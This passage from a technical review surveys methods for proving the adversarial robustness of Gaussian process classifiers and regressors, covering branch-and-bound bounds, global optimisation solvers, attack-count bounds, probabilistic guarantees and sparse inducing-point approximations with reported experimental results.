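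The argument does not apply when the number of perturbed coordinates is fixed, because the number of boxes in a full grid is then polynomial in 1/ε. It also relies on a specially constructed GP with a long length-scale and huge weights of alternating sign, so a given trained model may be much easier to certify.

### What the published experiments reached

Patanè and colleagues tested their method on models with 1,000 training points and a squared exponential kernel. They used a tolerance of 0.01 unless they state otherwise. The table lists the four two-class problems.

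| Dataset | Inputs to the model | Perturbed inputs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 2 | 2 | about 98% |
| Spam e-mails | 11 | 11 | about 93% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 196 | salient pixels only | about 98% |
| T-shirts and shirts | 196 | salient pixels only | about 90% |

The e-mail data had 57 features. Patanè and colleagues repeatedly fitted a linear classifier and dropped the least relevant feature until the accuracy began to fall, which left 11. They reduced the images from 28 × 28 to 14 × 14 pixels, mainly to make fitting easier. In each image, they perturbed only the pixels selected by SIFT, a standard method for detecting distinctive image features.

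These two ways of reducing the dimension lead to different guarantees. The spam model does not take the other 46 features as input, so a certificate covers every input that can affect its output. The image models use all 196 pixels. A certificate that lets ten of them vary holds only if the other 186 keep their exact values, so it does not cover a small change to the whole image.

#### Running times

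Blaas and colleagues measured how long it took to find the maximum probability for 50 images of 3s and 8s, with ε = 0.025 and between one and ten perturbed pixels. When each pixel could change by up to 0.125 in either direction, the computation took a few seconds on average with ten pixels. When each could change by up to 0.25, the average time rose from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds as the number of pixels increased beyond seven.

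In ten dimensions, doubling the width of a box multiplies its volume by 1,024, but here the running time grew far less. The search can rule out most of the extra volume in large boxes. If the rise from 5 to 250 seconds occurred between seven and ten pixels, each additional pixel multiplied the time by about 3.7. At that rate, 20 pixels would take more than three years per image. This is a rough extrapolation from one curve on one dataset, but it shows why the published experiments stay at around ten perturbed inputs. Patanè and colleagues name the exponential running time as a limitation of their approach.

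#### Robustness across test points

Patanè and colleagues used guaranteed ranges to compare models. For 50 random test points per dataset, they computed the difference between the highest and lowest class probability in a box extending 0.1 to either side of each point. On the synthetic data and the digits, models fitted with expectation propagation were about five times more robust by this measure than models fitted with the Laplace approximation. The difference was smallest for the spam data. Probabilities also varied less when the search for kernel parameters ran for more steps (10, 40 or 100).

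Blaas and colleagues compared both approximations with a long sampling run, which they treated as the correct posterior. On the synthetic data, the average distance from that posterior was 1.04 for Laplace and 0.14 for expectation propagation. On the digits, the distances were 0.52 and 0.32, and on the spam data they were nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.32. The more accurate approximation was also the more robust one, although three datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

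With ε = 0.01, the measure can overstate the range by up to 0.02, because it subtracts a guaranteed lower bound from a guaranteed upper bound and each is within ε of the true extreme. This error matters most for the images, where only a few pixels vary and the ranges are smallest.

#### What linear methods missed

Blaas and colleagues perturbed three pixels in an image of a 3, enlarging the box until each pixel could take any value from black to white. Branch-and-bound search found inputs in this box with a different predicted class. The gradient attack found none, even though the box was small enough that 16 slices per side would divide it into only 4,096 smaller boxes.

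Other methods based on linear approximations have similar problems. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the classifier's output near one point. On the synthetic data, Patanè and colleagues averaged LIME's explanations over 50 test points and got the opposite of the correct direction towards the first class. They also used their bounds to measure how the probability range changes when one input moves up or down. This measure gave nearly the same wrong direction as LIME with small boxes, but the correct direction with boxes extending 2.0 from each point.

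Patanè and colleagues also used both methods to choose which pixels to change in six images from three-class problems. The models always looked more robust with LIME's choices than with those based on guaranteed bounds. In some cases, changing the predicted class took more than three times as many pixels with LIME's choices.

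## Other ways to compute a guarantee

Patanè and colleagues' search bounds the output in one box at a time, and its running time limits it to about ten perturbed inputs. Engineers who use a GP to find the best design have to solve the same minimisation problem, and they have built solvers that handle many training points better. Other researchers avoid the search by proving a guarantee about a different quantity, such as the number of inputs an attacker has to change, or the probability that a function drawn from the posterior varies by more than a set amount.

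### Searching over the inputs alone

A general-purpose solver receives the model as a list of equations. In *Global Optimization of Gaussian processes*, Schweidtmann and colleagues count 2N + 2d + 2 variables in such a formulation, where N is the number of training points and d is the number of inputs. With 250 training points and two inputs, that makes 506 variables. The engineer can choose only two of them, and 504 equations determine the rest. The paper's reduced formulation gives the solver only the d inputs as variables.

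McCormick relaxations give a lower bound on the GP's mean over a box of inputs. A program works through the formula for the mean one operation at a time, and at each step it constructs a convex function that lies below the true value and a concave one that lies above it. The final convex function lies below the mean throughout the box, and a local search can find its minimum, which is the lower bound. The same procedure works for any formula built from operations with known relaxations, so an engineer can embed the GP in a larger model, such as one of a chemical plant.

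For terms with negative weights, the McCormick method gives the same chord that Patanè and colleagues use. For terms with positive weights, it replaces the squared distance with the chord of the squared distance, which is linear in x, and applies the kernel to that. In the two-point example on the box from 1 to 1.4, this gives a lower bound of −1.0335. The error is 0.0027, compared with 0.0007 for the tangents and chords and 0.061 for the crude bound.

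To measure running time, Schweidtmann and colleagues trained GPs on 10 to 500 samples of a function with two inputs and minimised the mean to a tolerance of 0.001. They repeated each size 50 times and fitted curves to the median times for the Matérn-5/2 kernel:

| Formulation | Fitted time in seconds | N = 100 | N = 250 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 1.053 × 10⁻⁴ · N^2.958 | 87 | 1,305 | not run |
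| Inputs only | 0.0022 · N^1.156 | 0.45 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The reported speed-up at N = 250 is 778, while the fitted curves give about 1,000. Each run had a 1,000-second limit, so the reported figure may be too low.

Both formulations examined a similar number of boxes, but the reduced formulation spent less time on each. Tighter relaxations of the kernel lowered the number of boxes and cut the reduced formulation's time by another factor of 14. However, the almost linear growth in N depends on the solver. These times come from MAiNGO, the group's own software. With BARON, a commercial solver, the number of boxes rose steeply with N in both formulations.

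Problems that involve the variance are much harder. One test case used 78 measurements of a chemical reaction with four inputs to maximise the predicted yield while keeping an impurity below a limit with a probability of at least 95%. (The constraint used 1.96 standard deviations, which corresponds to 97.5% for a one-sided limit.) After 24 hours, the best solution had a yield of 226.5 and the proven upper bound was 244.8, a gap of 8%. The solver finished another problem involving both mean and variance, with 63 data points and three inputs, in 405 seconds.

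### Spending effort on the terms that matter

A training point's kernel term is small and nearly constant far from that point, so bounding it tightly there gains little. Tang and colleagues use this in a method for the exact posterior mean. In each box, they compute how large each weighted kernel term can get in absolute value. If a term stays below 0.01, they give it constant limits, as in the crude bound. For the other terms, they divide the range of distances into six segments and use separate tangents and chords in each, which keeps the bound tight even on a large box.

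Selecting the right segment for each term requires yes-or-no variables. The lower bound for a single box is therefore a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a commercial solver called Gurobi has to solve it to global optimality. Tang and colleagues tested this on the reaction data, using only the means of the two GPs:

| Method (one core) | Boxes | Time (s) | Remaining gap |
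|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 110 | 33.5 | 0.10 |
| SCIP, a general-purpose solver | 66,222 | 106.9 | 0.10 |
| MAiNGO | 609,292 | 600 (limit) | 3.52 |
| BARON | 45,861 | 600 (limit) | 21.81 |

Processing each box took about 190 times as long as with SCIP, but the search needed 600 times fewer boxes. With two inputs, the method solved every instance with up to 1,500 training points within ten minutes on one core. With six inputs and 16 cores, it solved nearly all instances with 500 training points and most with 600.

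The tolerance in these tests was 0.1, ten times wider than the one Patanè and colleagues typically used. A smaller tolerance could require disproportionately more computation. The error from bounding the small terms with constants shrinks only in proportion to the box width, so the combined bound is first-order. Each small term adds at most 0.01 to the error, but a model with 1,000 training points may have hundreds of them. Lowering the 0.01 threshold reduces this error but makes the mixed-integer programmes larger.

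### Approximating the kernel

Bayesian optimisation uses a GP to choose the next experiment. A common rule is to pick the input that minimises the lower confidence bound, μ(x) − √β·√v(x), where β sets the weight given to uncertainty. *Global Optimization of Gaussian Process Acquisition Functions Using a Piecewise-Linear Kernel Approximation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) approximates the kernel with straight segments and then minimises this bound as a mixed-integer quadratic programme. Because a larger variance lowers the objective, the solver only needs an upper limit on the variance, which is the convex case.

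The method uses 7d segments per training point, where d is the number of inputs, and one yes-or-no variable per segment. With 30 training points and five inputs, there are 1,050 variables, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with their number. On random test functions, the average time rose from 2 seconds with one input to 11 with two, 866 with three and 3,199 with five. If the GP is a sum of functions of one input each, the program can optimise each coordinate separately, and five inputs took 22 seconds. Local searches finished in under four seconds. Their solutions were clearly worse with two inputs (−1.26 on average for the best local search, against −2.26), but the difference was negligible with five (−1.61 against −1.62).

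The solver's lower bound applies to the approximate GP. To turn it into a certificate for the original one, an engineer has to subtract the largest possible difference between the two. Let e be the largest error of the approximate kernel. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 and outputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Xie and colleagues prove that

$$|\mu(x)-\tilde\mu(x)|\le\frac{N^2 e}{\sigma^4}.$$

The segments give e = 0.022 for the squared exponential kernel. With N = 30 and noise σ = 0.1, the theorem then guarantees only that the means differ by at most 198,000. It shows that the approximation converges as the segments get shorter, but its bound is too loose to certify predictions at realistic settings.

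Much of this looseness comes from also approximating the kernel values between training points, which changes the weights. If the program keeps the exact weights t and approximates only the terms that depend on x, the approximate mean differs from the exact mean by at most e·Σ|tᵢ|. In the two-point example, this is 0.022 × 2.31 ≈ 0.05. An engineer could get a valid certificate by widening the bounds on the mean by that amount.

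Exact solvers for the lower confidence bound also exist. Tang and colleagues cite work by Georgiou and co-workers, who ran MAiNGO inside a Bayesian optimisation loop to compare global and local solutions.

### A guarantee for every input at once

A certificate for a box around one test point does not cover the next test point. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, prove a bound that holds for all inputs. It applies to an attacker who can change only a few coordinates but can change each by any amount, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.

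They count an attack as successful if it turns a confident classification into a confident wrong one. The thresholds for confidence are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the latent mean at the training points. They ignore the variance because it can only move a class probability closer to 0.5.

For a squared exponential kernel, the simplest version of the algorithm considers one coordinate at a time:

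1. Cut the coordinate's range into s slices.
2. For each pair of slices, take a change that starts in one and ends in the other. For every training point, bound how much its kernel term can rise.
3. Add up these bounds. The kernel is a product of one factor per coordinate, so the sum is a set of N hills and hollows over the other d − 1 coordinates. An upper bound on its highest point limits the change in the mean.
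4. Keep the largest limit over all pairs of slices.

Changing n coordinates one after another can move the mean by at most the sum of the n largest per-coordinate limits. If the sum of the two largest is less than the distance between the thresholds, an attacker has to change at least three coordinates. This requires computing about ds² bounds. Smith and colleagues' method can also slice n coordinates jointly, which gives tighter limits but increases the computation to O((ds²)ⁿ).

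#### Finding the highest point of a sum of hills

Step 3 is itself a global optimisation problem, which the algorithm of Smith and colleagues replaces with a simpler one. It first merges each hollow with a nearby hill. If their sum has its maximum y₀ at x₀, the algorithm replaces the sum with a single hill of height y₀ centred at x₀. This hill is never lower than the sum. Along the line through the centres of the original hill and hollow, the sum divided by a hill of height one centred at x₀ has the form Ae^(px) − Be^(qx) with 0 < p < q. This quotient has only one peak, at x₀, where it equals y₀, so the sum never exceeds the new hill on that line. Moving perpendicular to the line shrinks the sum and the new hill by the same factor, so the bound holds everywhere.

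The algorithm then projects the centres of the remaining hills onto the few directions in which they vary most. Projection never increases the distance between an input and a centre, so it cannot lower the sum's maximum. The algorithm then evaluates the sum on a grid. With grid spacing h, k directions and length-scale l, no point is further than h√k/2 from the grid. A sum of equally wide hills falls away from its peak no faster than a single hill, so dividing the largest grid value by exp(−h²k/(8l²)) gives an upper bound. For h = 0.5, k = 2 and l = 1, the bound is about 6% above the largest grid value.

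#### What the sparse classifier changed

As with the box bounds on the mean, every extra kernel term loosens the limits, so Smith and colleagues replaced the training set with a few inducing points. With 1,000 training images of handwritten 3s and 5s, two inducing points gave a guarantee of at least three changed pixels but an accuracy of only 78%. Five inducing points raised the accuracy above 90% but lowered the guarantee to two pixels. Part of this drop comes from the classifier itself, since closely spaced kernel terms can produce a steeper mean.

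Their largest model separated images of 0s and 1s with 475 pixels, using 1,000 training images and four inducing points. At a length-scale of 10, it classified every test image correctly, and an attacker would have to change at least 76 pixels. At a length-scale of 2.15, accuracy was 90.5% and the guarantee fell to 15 pixels. These two digits are unusually easy to tell apart. For spam e-mails with 57 features, the method could not rule out a successful attack on a single feature.

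For another classifier of 0s and 1s, the guarantee was three pixels and an attack succeeded with five, so the smallest number of pixels that can change the prediction lies between three and five. This kind of guarantee does not extend to small changes across a whole image, because it counts every altered pixel as one, however slight the change.

### Functions drawn from the posterior

A posterior mean can be flat simply because there are no data nearby. The mean is then easy to certify, although functions drawn from the posterior may vary a great deal. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli and colleagues bound the probability that a drawn function f drops by more than δ somewhere in the box:

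$$P\big(f(x^*)-f(x)>\delta\text{ for some }x\in T\big)\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{\eta^2}{2\xi}\right),\qquad \eta=\delta-\Delta\mu-I .$$

Here Δμ is the largest drop in the posterior mean, ξ is the largest variance of f(x\*) − f(x) in the box, and I is an upper limit on the expected maximum of the random part. The bound applies only if η is positive.

Checking inputs one at a time is not enough for such a statement. Cardelli and colleagues give the example of ten independent values that are each safe with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten are safe is only 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.2.

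The proof subtracts the mean and then uses the Borell–TIS inequality, which limits how far the maximum of a zero-mean GP can rise above its expected value. That expected value is unknown, so a second result, Dudley's entropy integral, provides the limit

$$I=12\int_0^{D/2}\sqrt{d_T\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{\sqrt{d_T}\,K\,w}{z}+1\Big)}\;dz .$$

D is the largest standard deviation of f(x) − f(x′) for any two points in the box, w is the box width, and K limits how fast this standard deviation grows with the distance between the points. Since D is at most √d_T·K·w, evaluating the integral shows that I is at most about 8·d_T·K·w.

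The factor of 12 makes the result loose on large boxes. In the two-point example, on the box from −0.5 to 0.5 with x\* = 0, K is about 0.71 and D is about 0.26, which gives I = 2.6. The mean drops by up to 0.645, so the theorem applies only for δ above 3.2. But at the right edge of the box, the probability that the function drops by more than 1.5 is only about 0.01%.

The tangents and chords give the limit on Δμ, and a convex quadratic programme with d + N + 1 variables gives the limit on ξ. Cardelli and colleagues applied the method to GPs trained on up to 2,000 images of handwritten digits and perturbed one small patch at a time. When they allowed each pixel to change by 0.15 instead of 0.05, the bound on the probability nearly doubled for some patches and stayed about the same for others.

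*Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning* (2024) changes the second step by measuring the rise from the median of the maximum instead of its expected value. The probability that the maximum exceeds its median by more than u is at most 1 − Φ(u/s), where s is the largest standard deviation. For u = 2s this bound is 2.3%, compared with 13.5% in the standard version for an equally large rise above the expected value. The median still has to be found, and if an engineer estimates it from simulated functions, the guarantee also depends on the sampling error.

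*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) applies the standard version to construct sets of safe states from a learned model. It scales the GP to keep the variance at or below one. The maximum then has at least a 95% probability of being no more than √(2 ln 20) ≈ 2.45 above its expected value, regardless of the number of training points.

All of these probabilities refer to the posterior, not to the unknown function.

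### A formula from two training points

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, use neither a search nor the full training set. They fit a GP to class labels of 1 and −1 and classify an input by drawing a random value from the posterior and taking its sign. Their bound on the probability of a wrong sign after a perturbation depends on only two training points, the original input x₁ and the nearest point x₂ of the other class. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, it is

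$$P(\text{wrong class})<\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu_2}{\sigma_2}\right),\qquad \mu_2=\frac{k(x_1,x)-k(x_2,x)}{1-k(x_1,x_2)}-\varepsilon ,$$

where σ₂ is the posterior standard deviation of a GP trained on just those two points, and x is the perturbed input closest to x₂. In this formula, ε stands for the largest difference between the mean of the full model and that of the two-point model, not for a search tolerance.

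The two-point example has no other data, so ε = 0. Moving the input from −1 to −0.5 gives μ₂ = 0.645 and σ₂ = 0.42, and the probability of the wrong class is 6.3%.

With more data, it is difficult to establish a valid ε. The theorem assumes that the difference stays within ε for every perturbation of the given size. Proving this requires bounding the full model's mean over a region, which is the computation the formula was meant to avoid.

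Maeshima and Otsuka set ε to zero in their experiments. They trained models on pairs of ImageNet classes with 500 images each and 150,528 inputs per image, far more than any of the search methods can handle. Finding the nearest pair takes only about 4 × 10¹⁰ operations. The formula gave a higher probability than the full model for most images but not all, so without a proven ε it is an estimate rather than a bound.

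Even if the guarantee held, it would be weak. The nearest image of the other class was about 90 units away on average, while the perturbation had size 10 and the kernel fell to e⁻² or less over that distance. For an image with a typical nearest neighbour, the formula allows the wrong class with a probability between 33% and 50%, depending on the kernel parameters, where 50% is no better than chance.

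### Which results are proofs

In the table, "proof" means a proof about the trained model, up to the rounding errors and numerical tolerances of the solver.

| Method | What it bounds | Growth with N and d | Largest case reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Optimization of Gaussian processes* | minimum of the mean, or of a function of mean and variance | N terms per box for the mean; boxes exponential in d | N = 500, d = 2 (mean only) | proof |
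| Tang and colleagues | minimum of the mean | one mixed-integer programme per box; boxes exponential in d | N = 1,500, d = 2; N = 600, d = 6 | proof |
| Xie and colleagues | minimum of the lower confidence bound | 7dN yes-or-no variables; exponential in the worst case | d = 5 | proof for an approximate model |
| Smith and colleagues | number of coordinates an attacker must change | about ds² bounds with N terms each | N = 1,000 with 4 inducing points, d = 475 | proof |
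| *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* | probability that a drawn function varies by more than δ | quadratic programme with d + N + 1 variables; refinement exponential in d | N = 2,000, images of digits | proof of a limit on a probability |
| Maeshima and Otsuka | probability of a wrong class | O(Nd) per image | N = 1,000, d = 150,528 | holds only under an unproven assumption |

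## Inducing points: replacing N by M

An exact GP trained on 7,500 images has 7,500 kernel terms to bound in every box. A sparse approximation has only M terms, centred at M inducing points, and uses the N training points only during fitting, to set the weights. Smith and colleagues used such a classifier to tighten their limits on attacks. In branch-and-bound, fewer terms also mean less computation per box.

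### How M points summarise N

Let z₁, …, z_M be the inducing points and **u** the values of the function there. Given **u**, a GP without any other data predicts the value at x by interpolation, with mean **k**_M(x)ᵀK_MM⁻¹**u**. Here **k**_M(x) lists the M kernel values between x and the inducing points, and K_MM is the M × M matrix of kernel values among the inducing points. Sparse methods assume that the training data affect predictions only through **u**. In effect, they replace the full kernel matrix K with

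$$Q=K_{NM}K_{MM}^{-1}K_{MN},$$

where K_NM contains the kernel values between training and inducing points. The difference k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Qᵢᵢ is never negative. It is the part of the prior variance at xᵢ that the inducing points leave unexplained.

The three approximations that Patanè and colleagues tested treat this unexplained part differently:

- DTC (deterministic training conditional) ignores it and treats the interpolated value at each training point as exact.
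- FIC (fully independent conditional) adds it to the noise variance at that training point, so points far from all inducing points have less influence.
- The variational method (VAR) uses the same prediction formulas as DTC in regression. When it chooses the kernel parameters, however, it subtracts the total unexplained variance, divided by 2σ², from the log marginal likelihood.

Let Λ be a diagonal matrix that contains the noise variance of each training point, including the addition made by FIC. For regression, all three methods then give

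$$t=A^{-1}K_{MN}\Lambda^{-1}y,\qquad S=K_{MM}^{-1}-A^{-1},\qquad A=K_{MM}+K_{MN}\Lambda^{-1}K_{NM}.$$

Computing A takes about NM² operations and factorising it takes M³/3, so fitting takes O(NM² + M³) time. With N = 10,000 and M = 100, this is about 10⁸ operations, compared with 3.3 × 10¹¹ for the exact model. The largest matrix takes up 8 MB instead of 800 MB.

With a single inducing point at −1 in the two-point example, the DTC and FIC means are each one hill centred at −1, which cannot fit both observations. DTC gives both observations equal weight, so its hill is the least-squares fit, with height 0.85. FIC assigns a noise variance of 0.98 to the observation at 1 and none to the one at −1, so its hill has height 1. Neither mean has the hollow at 1, where the exact mean is −1. With inducing points at both −1 and 1, Q equals K and both methods return the exact model.

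### The same bounds over fewer points

The sparse mean is a weighted sum of M kernel terms, and the sparse variance is k(x, x) minus a quadratic form in M kernel values. Both have the same form as in the exact model, so Patanè and colleagues apply their method unchanged, with the inducing points in place of the training points.

The convex programme for the upper bound on the variance requires S to have no negative eigenvalues. This holds for the S above, because A is K_MM plus a positive semidefinite matrix, so A⁻¹ is at most K_MM⁻¹. Some software instead trains a free covariance matrix C for **u**, which gives S = K_MM⁻¹(K_MM − C)K_MM⁻¹. If training stops early, C may exceed K_MM in some direction, which makes the programme non-convex. The software should therefore check the eigenvalues of S before starting a search.

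For d = 10 inputs, replacing 1,000 training points with 100 inducing points cuts the number of variables in the larger formulation from 12,010 to 1,210 (10 + 200 + 1,000). The table uses the same cost formulas as before.

| Operations, d = 10 | Exact, N = 1,000 | Sparse, M = 100 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 32-fold |
| One bound on the mean | 1.7 × 10⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁴ | 10-fold |
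| Variance bounds from the centre of the box | 2.3 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁴ | 43-fold |
| Upper bound on the variance, quadratic programme | 1.7 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10⁹ | 980-fold |
| Lower bound on the variance, linear programmes | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 7.3 × 10¹⁰ | 4,100-fold |

Inducing points save the most in the steps that take the most operations, because the operation count of those steps grows with a higher power of the number of terms. In regression, where only the mean matters, the number of operations falls only by a factor of N/M. For example, the journal version of the paper by Patanè and colleagues adds a regression model of water quality with 16 inputs, 14 outputs and 530 training points. With 100 inducing points, each bound on the mean would take about a fifth as many operations.

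After fitting, none of these operation counts depends on N. With M = 100, bounding a box takes the same number of operations whether the model was fitted to a thousand training points or ten million.

Patanè and colleagues write that sparse GPs "can significantly reduce the time requirement", but neither the preprint nor the journal version reports running times for the sparse models. The README of their code, *check GPclass*, has instructions for the other classification experiments but not for the one with sparse models. The reductions in the table are therefore predictions from worst-case formulas. Those formulas greatly overestimated the running times of the exact classifiers, so the actual reductions could be much smaller.

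### What happens to the number of boxes

With inducing points, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of perturbed inputs. In the timings by Blaas and colleagues, each additional pixel multiplied the running time by roughly 3.7. At that rate, reducing the computation per box 4,100-fold would allow about six more pixels in the same time, and reducing it tenfold would allow fewer than two.

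The number of boxes can still change, because the sparse model has different weights. The error of the bound on the mean is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which was about 8,000 in the earlier example with N = 1,000 and σ = 0.1. In a sparse model, K_MM**t** equals the mean at the inducing points, so the weights can only be large if the mean is large there or K_MM has a small eigenvalue. With one input, a squared exponential kernel and ten inducing points spaced one length-scale apart, the eigenvalues of K_MM are at least 0.036. If the mean stays between −2 and 2, the sum is then at most 560, about 14 times less than in the exact model. If the same reduction held with five perturbed inputs, the cluster around a minimum could contain about 700 times fewer boxes.

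This advantage disappears when inducing points are too close together. At a spacing of half a length-scale, the guaranteed minimum eigenvalue is only 3 × 10⁻⁸, too small to usefully limit the weights. Neighbouring inducing points can then have huge weights of opposite sign, as the two close training points did in the exact model without noise. Software usually adds a small constant, called jitter, to the diagonal of K_MM to prevent this.

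The sparse approximation also changes the function. *Contraction rates for sparse variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (2021) compares exact and sparse posteriors in simulations with 40 and 10 inducing variables, and describes a sparse mean that is "far too smooth", with credible regions that are too wide. A smoother mean may stay further from the threshold, which lets the search stop earlier. But it may also be flatter around its minimum, which makes neighbouring boxes harder to rule out. The weights and the smoothness determine whether a sparse model needs more or fewer boxes than the exact one, so an engineer has to run the search to find out.

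### Robustness of sparse classifiers

Patanè and colleagues measured how the three approximations affect robustness. They used expectation propagation to train classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, or T-shirts from shirts, on 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 images. They chose 100 to 500 inducing points at random from the training images, so models trained on 250 images cannot have had more than 250 inducing points.

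For each model, they took 50 random test images and let the pixels selected by SIFT change by up to 0.15 in either direction. They measured robustness as before, by the range of the class probability within each box. The table shows how robustness changed as the training set grew.

| Method | 3s and 8s | T-shirts and shirts |
|---|---|---|
| FIC | generally improved | generally improved |
| VAR | generally improved, but numerically unstable above 2,500 images | same |
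| DTC | slightly worse | stable |

With more than 2,500 training images, Patanè and colleagues had to increase the jitter to keep the variational computations stable. The results then varied more between test images, and robustness fell. Because this drop comes from the added jitter, it is not evidence that more data make variational models less robust.

The paper does not explain why the trend differs with DTC. One possibility is that DTC becomes overconfident. It treats all 7,500 images as if the inducing points explained them fully, so its variance may shrink too fast as the training set grows.

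The number of inducing points had little effect on robustness compared with the number of training points. This is encouraging for certification because using fewer inducing points requires less computation. With ten perturbed inputs, the complexity formulas predict that using 100 inducing points instead of 500 reduces the computation for the linear programmes by a factor of about 340. However, increasing both the training set size and the number of inducing points together raised accuracy by about 2% for the digits and 6% for the clothing.

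A sparse model can be robust but far from the exact one. In the two-point example, a single inducing point at 0 makes the two observations cancel. The mean is then zero everywhere, so the model is perfectly robust but has learned nothing from the data. The experiment also covers only two pairs of classes, one box size and randomly chosen inducing points.

### How many inducing points are enough

Closeness to the exact posterior is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the variational method, this divergence equals the gap between the log marginal likelihood and the objective that the method maximises. Let R be the unexplained variance summed over all training points. Part of the gap is the penalty R/(2σ²). If the observations come from the GP itself, the rest averages between zero and R/(2σ²), so the average divergence lies between R/(2σ²) and R/σ².

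R is a sum over the training points, so a larger dataset needs a better approximation to keep R the same. For the squared exponential kernel with normally distributed inputs, M can grow very slowly. With one input whose standard deviation equals the length-scale, and the best possible features, each additional feature cuts the unexplained variance to 38% of its previous value. Ten times as much data then requires only 2.4 more features to keep R the same. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk proved in *Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) that the divergence goes to zero with high probability if the number of inducing points grows in proportion to log N. In their experiment with M = C log N + C₀, the divergence fell as an inverse power of N.

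With d input dimensions, the upper bound on M becomes O((log N)ᵈ). *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) proves a lower bound of the same form. The lower bound holds for every way of choosing the inducing points and for any distribution of the observations, so a better selection method cannot remove d from the exponent.

The rates omit constants, which depend heavily on the length-scale. The next table gives the smallest number of features that leaves at most 1% of the prior variance unexplained on average, calculated from the known eigenvalues of the squared exponential kernel. Reaching the same threshold takes at least as many inducing points.

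| Inputs d | Length-scale equal to the standard deviation of the inputs | Length-scale five times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 |
| 5 | 2,370 | 14 |
| 10 | 2.8 million | 65 |

A hundred inducing points can therefore be plenty or far too few for a model with ten inputs. The number of perturbed inputs, d_T, determines the number of boxes but not the number of inducing points needed. An engineer who perturbs five pixels of a 196-pixel image still needs enough inducing points to describe how the function varies over all 196. A few hundred were enough for the classifiers of Patanè and colleagues, probably because images of two similar classes vary in far fewer than 196 directions and the function changes slowly along most of them.

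Leaving 1% unexplained is a loose standard. With N = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, R is 10, and the average divergence is between 500 and 1,000. With a single input and the shorter length-scale, reducing the average divergence to one or less takes 12 features instead of 5.

#### Rough kernels

Matérn kernels need more inducing points because their eigenvalues decay as a power law rather than geometrically. For Matérn-3/2 with one input dimension, the 2019 proof requires M to grow faster than N^(1/2) with inducing points, but only faster than N^(1/3) with features built from the kernel's eigenfunctions. Burt and colleagues leave open whether inducing points are actually worse or the bound is loose. Their 2020 lower bound for Matérn kernels also grows as a power of N, but it is far below the upper bound.

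The same eigenvalue argument suggests that with d input dimensions and Matérn parameter ν, M has to grow faster than N^(d/(2ν)). For Matérn-3/2, the exponent reaches one at d = 3. In three or more dimensions, a sparse model that stays this close to the exact posterior may therefore need about as many inducing points as training points.

A less demanding goal is to estimate the unknown function as well as the exact GP would. *Contraction rates for sparse variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* shows that for a Matérn kernel with parameter α and one-dimensional inputs, N^(1/(1+2α)) inducing variables are enough to learn the function at the best possible rate. For Matérn-3/2 and a million training points, this is about 32, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 to get close to the exact posterior. In the paper's simulations, the sparse posterior learned the function at the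 best possible rate even though its divergence from the exact posterior grew with N.

### Choosing the points

Patanè and colleagues chose inducing points at random. Other methods optimise the locations during training, which adds Md parameters.

In *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) choose the inducing points with a randomly pivoted Cholesky decomposition. This algorithm builds Q one column at a time, without storing the full matrix K, and picks each new training point with probability proportional to its unexplained variance. The selected points are called pivots. Because the unexplained variance is close to zero near a pivot, two pivots rarely lie close together. This spacing should keep the weights moderate, which tightens the bounds in a certificate.

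They trained classifiers to detect breast cancer in two datasets of 262,144 and 302,000 tissue images, using only 200 pivots (inducing points). In a test on 50,000 images, they compared 100, 200, 300 and 500 pivots. More pivots approximate the kernel better, but predictions were best with 200, and the calibration error (the mismatch between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) increased with the number of pivots.

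On the full datasets, the method reduced calibration error by up to 88% compared with neural networks and a variational GP with 512 inducing points at optimised locations. The comparison with the variational GP does not show which way of choosing points is better, because the two GPs also compute the posterior differently. Zheng and colleagues draw 1,000 samples of the values at the pivots instead of fitting one Gaussian.

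That choice also matters for certification because each sample has its own mean with 200 kernel terms, while all samples share the same variance formula. A program would therefore need 1,000 bounds on the mean in every box but only one pair of bounds on the variance. Certification is also limited because the inputs are 512 features computed by a neural network. A box of feature values does not correspond to a box of pixel values, and 512 perturbed inputs are far more than branch-and-bound can search.

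Inducing points can also be combined with the iterative solvers described earlier. Lin extends a stochastic gradient method for computing the posterior to inducing points, which lets it handle larger datasets.

### From the sparse model back to the exact GP

A certificate for a sparse GP applies only to that sparse GP. In the two-point example with one inducing point at −1, the DTC mean is positive everywhere, so a program can certify that this mean never falls below zero on the box from −3 to 3. The exact mean, however, falls to −1.03 on the same box.

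If the engineer deploys the sparse model, this causes no difficulty, because the certificate covers the model in use. If the engineer needs a guarantee for the exact GP, the bounds have to be widened by the largest possible difference between the two means. For regression with the same kernel parameters, this difference can be limited without fitting the exact model. Let μ̃ be the sparse mean and define

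$$w_i=\frac{y_i-\tilde\mu(x_i)}{\sigma^2},\qquad D^2=w^{\top}Kw-2\,w^{\top}K_{NM}t+t^{\top}K_{MM}t .$$

Then

$$|\mu(x)-\tilde\mu(x)|\le D\sqrt{v(x)}\quad\text{for every }x,$$

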